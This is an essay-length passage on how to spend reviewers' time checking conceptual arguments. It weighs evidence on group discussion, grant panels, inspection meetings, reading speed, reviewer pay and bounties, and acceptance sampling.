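Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave the task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups. If groups had succeeded only when some member would have solved the task alone, about 41% would have got it right. About 15 people would have to work separately to have a 75% chance that at least one of them solved it. So the groups also needed fewer person-hours, unless discussion took more than about two and a half times as long as working alone. Twenty groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

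*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) examines whether groups simply adopt their most confident member's answer. In two experiments, people who had answered a reasoning problem alone received a written argument for a different answer, with no indication of its writer's confidence. Many switched to the right answer and hardly any switched to a wrong one. In later experiments with real groups, a member who had the right answer nearly always persuaded the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants could then solve new problems of the same type alone, so they had understood the argument rather than just going along with it.

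All of these tasks have an answer that is hard to find but easy to recognise. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) called this property demonstrability and set out four conditions for it. The group must share a system of concepts for judging answers, and it must have enough information to reach the right one. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when somebody presents it. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to show why it is right.

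Some flaws in conceptual arguments come close to meeting these conditions. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that every agent with goals will resist being switched off. If a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, a reader can usually show this with an argument of the same form that has true premises and an absurd conclusion. A contradiction between two sections or a misreported source is also easy to point out. In these cases the group should accept the flaw once one reader explains it, and a five-minute explanation may save the others an hour of rereading.

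A reviewer can often show that an objection is correct but not how much it matters. One text in the dataset from Cooper and colleagues praises approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because voters can be honest without thinking strategically. A critique describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. She should vote for both A and B if C might win, but only for A if the real contest is between A and B, so she has to think strategically. Four raters agreed that the critique was correct, scoring it between 0.96 and 1, but their scores for its strength, or how badly it damaged the position, ranged from 0.55 to 0.94.

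The same goes for the inference from today's AI models to much stronger ones. A reviewer can point out the untested premise, but deciding whether it is reasonable takes judgement, and the puzzle experiments give little reason to expect the person with better judgement to win the argument.

### When nobody can show who is right

Panels that award research grants constantly make this type of judgement, since an application describes work that nobody has done yet. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers, divided them into four panels and gave the panels overlapping sets of applications from a pool of 25, all for cancer research. Three members of a panel read each application closely and scored it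 from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed each application in the better-scoring half for about 15 minutes.

After discussion, agreement rose within each panel but fell between panels. The three readers' average Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, rose from 0.09 to 0.55. The alpha for the panels' average scores fell from 0.23 before discussion to 0.10 for the readers' final scores, and to −0.05 once the rest of each panel had voted. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 points to 1.3.

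All four panels reviewed one application, which the study calls "Henry". The readers' average scores on each panel ranged from 2.3 to 3.3 at the start of the meetings and from 3.0 to 5.0 at the end, so the panels differed more after discussion than before it.

The transcripts suggest a partial explanation. Pier and colleagues counted 71 occasions on which panel members justified their own scores or challenged someone else's. In one case, all three readers had announced a final score of 4. The chair said that their concerns were serious and that 4 was a very high score, and all three changed to 5. They had agreed on what a 5 meant in that room without learning anything new about the application. Slides by Carnes and Pier (2017), *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report a correlation of 0.98 between the number of these exchanges and how far scores converged, but with only four panels this is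 little more than an illustration.

Panels could also disagree because discussion helps them act on real flaws. If one panel in four notices a real flaw and the discussion persuades all its members, that panel will move away from the other three because it is right. The study can't rule this out, because nobody planted flaws in the applications. The applications also all won funding eventually, and it is hard to agree on a ranking when the candidates are close in quality. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

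But other studies have found the same pattern. According to Pier and colleagues, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland, and discussion didn't make the evaluations more reliable. In a study of medical care by Hofer and colleagues (2000), pairs of reviewers agreed more with each other after discussion, but no more with reviewers from other pairs. If discussion usually led reviewers to the truth, separate groups should have moved closer together at least some of the time.

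Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010) estimated that discussion in review meetings made a practical difference to about 13% of applications at the National Institutes of Health. The study had no independent measure of quality, so some of those changes may have been for the worse.

### Does the first speaker win?

A review meeting would add little to one person's opinion if the group followed whoever spoke first. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested for this effect on 1,544 submissions to ICML, a leading machine learning conference. After the reviewers had written their reports, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer of each of 755 papers to open the online discussion. For the other 789, they asked the least favourable. They later asked the reviewer at the other extreme to join in, so that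 both groups of papers would have similar participants.

Reviewers complied often enough that the openers' scores differed widely between the two groups. On a scale of 1 to 6, openers had given an average score of 4.03 in the favourable group and 2.76 in the unfavourable one. Yet the conference accepted 21% of papers with a favourable opener and 25% with an unfavourable one. This difference is in the opposite direction to the one herding would produce, and it could easily be chance (*p* = 0.12).

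Earlier experiments had found that the first solution proposed in a group predicted the group's decision better than the members' initial opinions did. In those studies the first speakers chose themselves, so they may just have been more forceful people. The ICML reviewers had also committed to a view in writing before they saw anyone else's, which may have protected them from the first speaker's influence. Asking for written verdicts before a meeting takes almost no extra effort and preserves what each person saw.

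The ICML discussions made the reviewers agree more, as the grant panels did. The standard deviation of the scores for a paper fell from 1.1 to 0.9, while the average score rose by only 0.01. Some papers could have gained as much as others lost, so the small change in the average doesn't prove that the discussions were useless. But if the reviewers mostly moved their scores towards the middle, as the score changes suggest, the organisers could have got the same result by averaging the original scores.

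### What inspection meetings add

Software engineers have the best evidence on whether people find new faults by meeting. In a traditional inspection, several engineers read a design document or a piece of code separately and then go through it together. Lawrence Votta of AT&T Bell Laboratories reported in *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?* (1993) that engineers found only about 4% of the faults at the meeting itself. They had found the rest while reading alone, and then waited until they could all meet.

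A meeting can also lose faults that a reader has already found, because the reader forgets to raise them or lets the others talk them out of it. When Porter, Votta and Basili had teams inspect requirements documents, these losses cancelled out the gains. Johnson and Tjahjono compared groups of three that met with groups of three that didn't. The groups that met took more time and found no more faults, but they reported fewer false alarms, and the participants preferred meeting.

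Votta's figure allows a rough comparison per reviewer-hour. Three independent readers who each detect 30% of flaws together find about 66%. If a one-hour meeting of all three accounts for 4% of the final total, it raises the share of flaws found to about 68%. The meeting takes three reviewer-hours, so it adds just under one percentage point per reviewer-hour. A fourth independent reader who spends two hours adds about ten points, or five per reviewer-hour.

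The gap between adding a reader and holding a meeting narrows when readers share blind spots. If half of all flaws are invisible to every reader, a fourth reader adds only about one point per reviewer-hour, and the meeting adds 0.6. Neither is then a good use of time, and the team would do better to find a different sort of reader.

Software somewhat favors separate reading, because an engineer can often describe a fault in one line that any colleague will understand. An objection to a philosophical argument may need some discussion before others see it. Meetings could therefore be worth more for conceptual work than Votta's 4% suggests, and the Wason groups show that people can sometimes work out an answer together that none of them had. Still, the reasoning experiments used short puzzles that everyone tackled at once, and software inspections look much more like reviewing a long document.

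### Cheaper ways to talk

The simplest way to save reviewers' time is to invite fewer people. In Pier and colleagues' panels of 12, a 15-minute discussion took three reviewer-hours, and three quarters of that was the time of people who hadn't been assigned to read the application closely. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) surveyed grant reviewers and found that most had a good opinion of panel discussions, but some complained that the unassigned members took little part. Votta recommended keeping meetings as small as possible, or replacing them with conversations between two or three people, phone calls or written notes.

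Meeting in person doesn't seem to matter much either. In 2011, an American programme switched its panels of 7 to 12 experts from face-to-face meetings to teleconferences, and Carpenter and colleagues (2015) compared the effect of discussion before and after the switch. *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer* reports that the differences were statistically significant but small. It also cites evidence that larger panels give more reliable results.

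In the Delphi method, experts work from a written summary instead of meeting. Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Most of these studies asked for forecasts or numerical estimates, which researchers could check.

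For conceptual review, the summary would have to contain the objections themselves, such as "premise 3 uses 'goal' in two senses", so that reviewers can go back and check them. Learning only that the average score was 0.4 just gives them a reason to move towards 0.4. If three reviewers each spend 15 minutes on each of two further rounds, the exchange takes one and a half reviewer-hours, compared with three for a one-hour meeting. The drawback is that nobody can ask a follow-up question until the next round.

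A large group can also split into smaller ones for discussion. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018) reports an experiment in which 5,180 people at a live event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. Averaging the groups' agreed answers gave better estimates than averaging the individual ones. The average from as few as four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial guesses.

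Splitting nine reviewers into three groups is useful because the groups don't influence each other, though their verdicts on an argument can't be averaged in quite the same way as measurements of height. An hour's meeting takes nine reviewer-hours with either one group or three. With three groups, each person has 20 minutes to speak instead of less than seven, and the team can see whether separate discussions reach the same conclusion instead of getting only one verdict. If one group finds a specific flaw, it can send the objection to the others. If the groups only give different scores, as the grant panels did, the team learns not to put much trust in any of them.

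### When a meeting is worth its hours

A team can also meet only about the arguments on which its readers disagree, much as Cooper and colleagues do with their ratings. In a hypothetical batch of 100 arguments, 20 are flawed, and three independent readers each notice 30% of the flaws and wrongly object to 5% of the sound arguments. The readers will disagree on 24 arguments, roughly 13 flawed and 11 sound. A one-hour meeting on each of those 24 takes 72 reviewer-hours in total, while meeting about all 100 would take 300.

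The average time per argument falls from nine reviewer-hours to 6.7, so the team of ten in the earlier example, with 100 reviewer-hours a week, could review 15 arguments instead of 11. Reviewers would also meet to decide whether a particular objection is right, and discussion has its best record on definite questions like this. The readers should compare their written objections as well as their scores, because three people can give an argument 0.6 for incompatible reasons.

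Meeting only about disagreements cannot catch the seven flawed arguments that all three readers passed. Meeting about every argument would take another 228 reviewer-hours and, at Votta's rate, find about half a flaw more. Having a fourth person read all 100 arguments would take 200 hours and find two more flaws, though it would also produce a few more false alarms to sort out.

It may still be worth meeting about a few of the arguments that every reviewer passed. Many later claims or an important decision may depend on one of these arguments, and missing a flaw in it could do far more harm than spending three reviewer-hours on a meeting. The Wason groups got the right answer much more often than their members would have alone, but they were working on an unsolved problem. Reviewers who have all approved an argument may feel that they have nothing left to solve, so the meeting would need its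 own task, such as producing the strongest objection they can and then trying to answer it.

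## Do more time and better pay make reviewers catch more?

A team with spare hours can ask its existing reviewers to read more slowly, or pay them to be more careful, instead of adding a fourth reader or holding a meeting. Both options assume that reviewers miss flaws they could have found, which is true for only some kinds of error.

### Philosophers who stop to think

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether expertise and extra thought protect people's judgement from irrelevant influences. They gave short moral puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. In the Switch puzzle, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push puzzle, someone can save the five only by shoving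 a hiker in front of the boxcar.

Participants' verdicts depended on which case came first, though they shouldn't have. When Switch came first, 24% of participants rated the two cases as morally equivalent, compared with 45% when Push came first. Order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, and specialists in ethics no less than other philosophers. Wording had an even larger effect. In a choice between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, 79% of philosophers chose the risky one when the options described how many people would die, but only 32% did when equivalent options described how many would be saved.

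Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Their median response time for the first boxcar puzzle was 98 seconds, against 49 for the other participants, but order and wording affected their answers no less. The extra thought did change some answers, since 39% of them rated the two boxcar cases as equivalent, compared with 54% of the others.

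A reviewer might spend hours rather than a minute and a half, and judging a puzzle isn't the same as looking for a flaw in an argument. But reviewers of conceptual work often test a principle against their judgements about cases, and the author usually chooses the order and wording of those cases. Two easy precautions are to give reviewers the examples in different orders and to have them rewrite a case before judging it. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants had just seen a similar disaster described the opposite way, their choices moved closer to an even split. They may only have wanted to be consistent with their previous answer, but the contrasting description affected their choices more than the delay did.

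### When a second look helps

*Fake News, Fast and Slow* (2020), by Bago, Rand and Pennycook, found that deliberation helped people tell true news headlines from false ones. Participants first judged whether headlines were accurate while under time pressure and holding a pattern of dots in memory. They then judged the same headlines again with no time limit or distraction. The second time, they believed fewer false headlines, but their belief in true ones hardly changed, so they had not just become more suspicious.

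Many participants probably already knew something that made a false headline implausible, and needed a moment to recall it. The weak objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument is similar, because the page contains everything a reader needs to spot the mistake.

*Fast Logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) used the same two-answer method on logic problems. Most people who ended with the right answer had already given it under time pressure, and relatively few had corrected themselves. A team that asks every reviewer to reread an argument should likewise expect many of them to repeat their first verdict, right or wrong.

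### Reading speed

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs, in which software developers had reviewed their own work. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after adjustment for the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of those in their designs.

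*Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), by Jason Cohen, describes about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. They also found little after the first 60 to 90 minutes of a sitting. Cohen's company sells code-review software, and the study didn't assign reading speeds at random, so some reviewers may have read quickly because the code had few defects. Still, both studies suggest that hurrying makes reviewers catch less, and Cohen's suggests dividing a six-hour review into several sittings.

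At 50 lines a page, 200 lines an hour is four pages an hour, so a 20-page essay would take five hours, close to what referees report spending on a journal review. The comparison is crude because philosophical prose has no standard number of steps per page. A reviewer can read a page of scene-setting in a minute and spend an hour on one sentence that introduces a definition.

### Hours of attention and days of delay

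A referee who spends six hours reading a paper uses six reviewer-hours, whether they finish on the day it arrives or keep it for six weeks. The delay holds up the author and anyone waiting to rely on the result, but it doesn't reduce how many arguments the reviewers can cover.

A longer wait means more unfinished reviews. If a team completes 11 arguments a week and each takes four weeks from arrival to verdict, about 44 are open at any time. Cutting the wait to one week leaves 11 open, but the team still completes 11 a week. Putting an argument aside overnight may even help the reviewer see it afresh, though it means some rereading. Asking a reviewer to "take more time" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean allowing three more weeks before the verdict, which doesn't reduce the team's capacity, or spending three more hours on every argument, which could halve the number the team covers.

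### Sixty hours and sixty flawed arguments

Suppose a team has 60 reviewer-hours and 60 arguments, each containing one serious flaw. It can spend an hour on every argument or three hours on each of 20. The better plan depends on how the detection rate grows with reading time.

One simple assumption is that the chance of having found the flaw after *t* hours is

*d*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*).

This gives 63% after one hour, 86% after two and 95% after three. Each hour finds less than the one before because there is less likely to be a flaw left to find. Spending an hour on every argument finds about 38 flaws, about twice as many as the 19 found by spending three hours on each of 20 arguments.

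Now suppose the reader needs two hours to understand what the argument claims and how its parts depend on each other, and can't find any flaws until then. After that, detection follows the same curve as before. The broad plan then finds no flaws, and the deep plan finds about 13.

The table shows some cases in between. The last column gives the time to spend reading each argument in order to find the most flaws within the 60 hours.

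| Reading needed before any flaw can be found | Flaws found: one hour on all 60 | Flaws found: three hours on 20 | Best time per argument (flaws found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 19 | 1 hour (38) |
| 30 minutes | 24 | 18 | 1.4 hours (25) |
| 1 hour | 0 | 17 | 2.1 hours (19) |
| 2 hours | 0 | 13 | 3.5 hours (13) |

The two plans give the same result when the initial reading takes about 38 minutes, and the broad plan finds more when it takes less. If the team doesn't know how long the initial reading takes, the deep plan is safer because its result varies only between 13 and 19, while the broad plan's varies between 0 and 38.

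The curve that leaves out initial reading time can't be right for long arguments. It implies that a reviewer who spent one minute on each of 3,600 flawed essays would find nearly 60 flaws, although nobody can follow an essay in a minute. It fits short texts better, such as the one-paragraph critiques that raters score in 5 to 15 minutes.

For longer conceptual arguments, how much extra time helps depends on the kind of flaw. A reviewer may notice a contradiction between two paragraphs on a first reading. It takes longer to discover that a definition of "deception" fits all the author's examples but excludes an obvious case, or that three seemingly separate lines of evidence depend on the same assumption. A realistic batch would contain both kinds of flaw.

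If half of the 60 flaws follow the first curve and half need two hours of preparation, the broad plan finds 19 flaws, all of them easy, and the deep plan finds about 16, six of them hard. But the deep plan is better if missing a hard flaw does more than one and a half times as much harm as missing an easy one.

A high proportion of the flaws in AI-written arguments may be hard to spot, if training on human approval has already removed the easy ones. Deep review would then be more worthwhile for AI output than for student essays, though nobody has measured how the number of flaws caught changes with review time for either.

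Reviewers of the altered BMJ papers found about 30% of the major errors in roughly two hours. If detection followed a smooth exponential curve through that point, reviewers would find about ten flaws by spending an hour on each of 60 arguments and about eight by spending three hours on each of 20. The broad plan's advantage would almost disappear, because reviewers working at this rate would still have missed most of the flaws after three hours.

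Teams might also avoid making every reader repeat the slow preparation. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked its team how to make evaluations more timely. According to its *Response Synthesis* (2026), the AI researcher Lorenzo Pacchiardi proposed asking reviewers about specific cruxes in a paper, so that even an hour of work would be useful. One person would have to read the whole argument carefully and choose the questions. A specialist could then spend the hour on, say, whether a result about small models supports premise 4. But the specialist won't find a flaw in premise 2 if the first reader didn't think to ask about it.

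### High stakes, more effort, similar answers

Paying reviewers can get more hours from them, or more effort in each hour. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested how far very large payments improve reasoning in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023). They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that usually produce errors, including the Wason card puzzle. Some students earned nothing for a correct answer, some could earn an ordinary laboratory payment, and others more than a month's income.

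The largest payments raised response times by 40%, so the students tried harder. Accuracy improved slightly on some problems and not at all on others, and the money didn't come close to eliminating the error on any of them. Discussion helped much more with the Wason task in Moshman and Geil's experiment. The two studies used different people and procedures, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that another person's argument helps someone stuck on this type of problem more than a reward does.

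*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies and found that payment most often made no difference to average performance. Payment helped mainly in tasks where more effort produces better results, such as memory and clerical tasks. It did little when people lacked the skill to solve the problem or were already trying as hard as was useful.

More time and better pay probably help with some parts of reviewing a conceptual argument more than others. Checking whether a cited paper supports the claim attached to it is tedious, and a reviewer may do it only if paid. Noticing that "goal" has changed meaning between two sections depends partly on patience. Thinking of a counterexample that nobody in the field has thought of depends on ability and luck, and a larger fee probably won't help much.

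### What happened when journals paid

Payment can separately affect how many people agree to review, how fast they finish and how good their reports are. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor measured all three in an experiment with about 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*, reported in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014). They randomly assigned each referee a six-week deadline, a four-week deadline, a four-week deadline with $100 for meeting it, or a six-week deadline with their turnaround time posted publicly.

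The shorter deadline alone cut the median review time by about 12 days, and the $100 payment cut it by about another eight. Publishing referees' turnaround times had a smaller effect, mostly on tenured professors. None of these measures made much difference to the share of people who agreed to review or to the quality of the reports. After the payments stopped, referees didn't become slower than the unpaid four-week group, which is evidence against the concern economists sometimes raise that payment destroys people's willingness to work for nothing.

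Cotton and colleagues (2025) tested a larger fee in a more recent trial at *Critical Care Medicine*, a journal for intensive-care doctors, reported in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*. They offered $250 per review in some two-week periods and nothing in others. With the fee, 53% of those invited agreed to review, compared with 48% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. About 50% of invitations with the fee led to a completed review, compared with 42% of those without it. Paid reviewers finished about a day sooner, but their reviews were no better.

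The fee looks expensive because the journal would have received most of the reviews anyway. For every 100 invitations, it would pay $12,500 for 50 reviews, eight more than it would have received without paying. Each additional review would therefore cost about $1,600, more than six times the $250 fee.

In a pilot described in the preprint *Fast & Fair peer review*, *Biology Open* both recruited reviewers before papers arrived and paid them £220 per review. First decisions took an average of 4.6 working days, compared with about 38 days for ordinary submissions, and editors were satisfied with the reports. The journal's editor-in-chief, Daniel Gorelick, wants to improve both the efficiency and the rigour of peer review, according to Wilson (2026), in *ECR Asks*. The pilot is much better evidence about efficiency than about rigour. Even for efficiency, it had no randomly chosen comparison group,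 and recruiting reviewers in advance removes a large source of delay whether or not they are paid.

| Journal | Payment | Agreement to review | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Public Economics* | $100 for meeting a four-week deadline | Little or no change | About 8 days faster than with the same deadline unpaid | Little or no change |
| *Critical Care Medicine* | $250 | 53%, against 48% unpaid | About a day faster | No improvement |
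| *Biology Open* | £220, with reviewers recruited in advance | No comparison | 4.6 working days to a decision, against about 38 days | Editors satisfied, no controlled comparison |

None of these journals planted errors in the papers, so "quality" means what editors could see in the reports. A detailed, polite and useful report can still miss the one flaw that matters. The trials show no sign that pay affects detection, but they can't rule it out. They do show that pay and deadlines can reduce delays, which is good for authors but doesn't increase review capacity.

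### What the Alignment Journal pays

The most relevant attempt to pay for conceptual review is the Alignment Journal, a new, philanthropically funded journal for research on understanding and steering AI systems. Its scope includes decision theory, moral philosophy and any conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Reviewers must consider whether arguments are sound, and the journal invites papers that refute published results.

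Its organisers tested paying reviewers for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. A "useful" review earned $200 and an "excellent" one $400. One reviewer for each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a reviewer abstract, a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats. The cost was about $850 per paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus the abstract.

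The Alignment Journal then published a more generous plan, with average spending of about $3,000 per paper and most reviewers earning $500 to $2,000. Its example of a fee schedule had four parts:

- a base payment of $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices;
- double the base payment for an excellent review;
- $100 for each week that the review arrives before a four-week deadline;
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

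A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $500 plus $100, or $600. An excellent review delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,000 plus $200 plus $300, or $1,500.

Aczel and colleagues used a rate of $69.25 an hour for American reviewers. At that rate, $3,000 would cover about 43 reviewer-hours and $850 about 12. Ordinary journals use about 15 reviewer-hours per manuscript, so the plan could pay for unusually deep review. But the schedule rewards pages, speed and perceived quality, and doesn't require anyone to work 43 hours.

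Suppose a reviewer could write an acceptable report on the 20-page paper in two hours. The base payment of $500 would be $250 an hour. If eight more hours would certainly make the report excellent, the reviewer would earn another $500 for them, or $62.50 an hour. That is slightly less than Aczel and colleagues' rate, and much less if the reviewer isn't sure of getting the bonus. The doubled payment helps, but a reviewer motivated only by money might still prefer to write several quick reports.

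The bonus also depends on somebody recognising an excellent review, which the journal suggests editors, authors or other reviewers could do. They can judge the objections in a report but not how many flaws the reviewer missed, so editors might also tie part of the pay to spot checks with known errors.

The organisers expect other problems. Reviewers may dispute the ratings or suspect that a favourable verdict pays better, and editors may reward their friends. A per-page fee makes long papers expensive to review, which could push editors towards short ones, but the organisers think that may be fair because long papers take longer to read. They call the payments an experiment that they may change or abandon.

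At ODYSSEY, first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference. Payment may need to cover the whole exchange with the author, or reviewers may have slowed only because the conference deadline had passed. When the organisers published these observations, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or surveyed them about the payments.

*The Alignment Journal* opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). It now pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reports, but it hasn't been open long enough to show whether the money helps them find more flaws. Even a successful launch wouldn't show that, but the journal could test it by offering randomly assigned fees to review papers with known flaws and counting how many of the flaws reviewers find.

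Other organisations pay less. The Unjournal's *For prospective evaluators* lists $100 to $300 per evaluation plus $100 for promptness, and commits to an average of $450 including prizes. ResearchHub's *Peer Review Guidelines* offer $150 in the platform's own cryptocurrency for each of at most two reviews per paper, which editors choose for quality. This contest may encourage effort, but if four people each spend six hours reviewing a paper, at least two of them earn nothing and may not review for the platform again.

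### Paying for each error

The ERROR project, which Malte Elson and colleagues started at the University of Bern in 2024, offers reviewers a bounty for finding mistakes in published scientific papers. Reviewers receive up to 1,000 Swiss francs for the check and up to 2,500 more depending on how serious the errors are. Authors who agree to take part also receive a small payment, and an extra one if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

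This addresses the Alignment Journal's difficulty with quick, acceptable reports, because reviewers earn more for finding something important. The basic fee ensures that someone who carefully checks a sound paper is still paid. But the project mostly suits papers with data, code and calculations, where a reviewer can rerun an analysis and show that a number is wrong. With a conceptual argument, the author and the reviewer might disagree indefinitely about whether an ambiguous term is a serious error, and payment would depend on the answer.

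Bounties open to everyone also attract worthless reports, and AI has made this worse. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, had paid outsiders for reporting security vulnerabilities since 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explained why the payments would stop at the end of January. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025, amid a stream of plausible but worthless AI-generated reports.

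Even invalid reports took up the security team's limited time. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that three or four members of the team typically looked at each report, for 30 minutes to a few hours. At the low end, three people working for 30 minutes is 1.5 reviewer-hours per report. At that rate, the team needs ten reviewer-hours to find each real vulnerability if 15% of reports are valid, and 30 if only 5% are.

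People submit so many claims because chatbots make even unlikely ones worth submitting. A person who submits a claim with a 2% chance of winning $500 can expect $10. That isn't worth an afternoon of writing, but it is worth the minute it takes to have a chatbot write the claim, and the person can do it a hundred times. The developers pay nothing for the 98 or so bad claims, but they still have to read them.

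A refundable deposit would discourage claims that are unlikely to succeed. If claimants lose $20 whenever the team rejects a report, a claim with a 2% chance of success wins $10 on average but loses $19.60. Someone who is 80% sure of a finding would expect to win $400 on average and lose $4. But honest outsiders with little money, or little trust in the judges, may stay away. That risk is greater for conceptual work, where a claimant could lose the deposit over a reasonable difference of opinion.

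AI-assisted reports can be useful. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to look for faults in curl and sent its developers a long list of suspected ones. Many were real, and Stenberg praised the results. Rogers had checked the tools' output before passing it on. An invited reviewer with a reputation to protect also has a reason to check AI output, so ERROR's practice of choosing its reviewers is probably a better model for conceptual arguments than an open bounty.

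### New reviewers or the same ones

If a journal pays a philosopher to review a paper, the hours may come from the philosopher's free time, from another journal's review or from research. Only using free time clearly adds to the total amount of useful work, and free time is limited. In The Unjournal's survey, Pacchiardi said that paying more lets people drop other priorities, which describes shifting attention from one task to another.

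Moving reviewers' attention may be exactly what a laboratory wants when it needs a particular safety argument checked, since an hour spent on that argument could matter more than an hour spent on an unrelated paper. The benefits shrink when several organisations bid for the same specialists, because each pays more per review and the field as a whole gets few additional hours.

There is limited evidence on whether extra reviewing for one journal takes time away from others. Chetty and colleagues found that their treatments had little effect on how quickly the same referees worked for other journals. But they offered only $100, and doing a task sooner is much easier than finding ten extra hours a week. The trial at *Critical Care Medicine* followed only that journal, so the additional reviews there may have replaced reviews elsewhere.

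The Alignment Journal cites a survey in which 75% of editors said that finding willing reviewers was the hardest part of their job. The journal promises to pay its reviewers. Around the time it opened, its home page listed four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewer places filled and no reviewers for two of the papers. The papers may have only just been listed, so the count is weak evidence about the effect of the fees, but it does show that promising to pay doesn't fill every place immediately.

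The organisers think researchers should spend between zero and a quarter of their working hours on review, or at most ten hours of a 40-hour week, and that it would be a mistake to have people give up their own research to review full-time. If payment persuaded ten researchers to go from two hours of review a week to ten, it would add 80 hours of review a week, enough to review about nine more arguments at nine hours each. It could also take 80 hours a week away from research in the same field, some of which might have produced better methods of review.

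Some of the best-qualified people can't be paid to review. The journal notes that employees of the UK's AI Security Institute and the American national laboratories mostly can't accept payment, and neither can many foreign students on education visas. It plans to let reviewers direct their fees to a charity, but expects this to motivate them less.

Over several years, steady pay could create new reviewers by giving philosophers, mathematicians and economists a reason to learn the background. Existing experts would initially have to spend time training them and checking their early work. If an expert spends 40 hours preparing a newcomer who then reviews for five hours a week, the newcomer takes eight weeks to make up that time, or longer if they find fewer flaws per hour than the expert. This is worthwhile for a field with years to prepare, but it doesn't help a team that has to judge a thousand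 arguments this week.

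## Can reviewers check a sample and trust the rest?

A team that can't read a thousand arguments this week can read a random sample and use the results to decide how far to rely on the rest. Factories have used this method, called acceptance sampling, since the 1920s. Firing a cartridge uses it up, so inspectors fire a few from each batch and accept the batch if no more than a set number fail.

### How many arguments to read

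Suppose a share *p* of the arguments is flawed, and reviewers notice every flaw they meet. The chance that *n* randomly chosen arguments are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one flaw, that figure has to be 5% or less, which requires

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

At a flaw rate of 1%, this gives 299 arguments after rounding up. A handy approximation is three divided by the flaw rate.

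If reviewers notice only a share *d* of flaws, their chance of finding one in any given argument is *pd*, so *pd* replaces *p* in the formula. With the 30% detection rate from the BMJ trials, the required sample grows from 299 arguments to 998. Vets use the same calculation to show that a herd or a country is free from infection when their tests miss some infected animals, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*.

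| Flaw rate to detect | Sample if reviewers notice every flaw | Sample if they notice 30% | Reviewer-hours for the larger sample, at two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99 | 198 |
| 5% | 59 | 199 | 398 |
| 1% | 299 | 998 | 1,996 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,985 | 19,970 |

Short texts take much less time. Cooper and colleagues report that rating a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes. At that rate, a sample of 299 critiques would take 25 to 75 reviewer-hours, and a sample of 998 would take 83 to 250. With discussion as thorough as in their agreement test, the 299 would take roughly 300 to 670 reviewer-hours. For longer arguments, at two hours each, the sample of 998 would take the ten-person team 20 weeks at 100 reviewer-hours a week.

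Giving each sampled argument to three readers doesn't save time. If they err independently, they find 66% of flaws together, and the required sample falls from 998 arguments to 455. But reviewing 455 arguments at six reviewer-hours each takes 2,730 hours, while having one reader check each of the 998 takes 1,996. For this purpose, it is better to spread readers over more arguments, unless a single reader would miss kinds of flaws that the others would catch.

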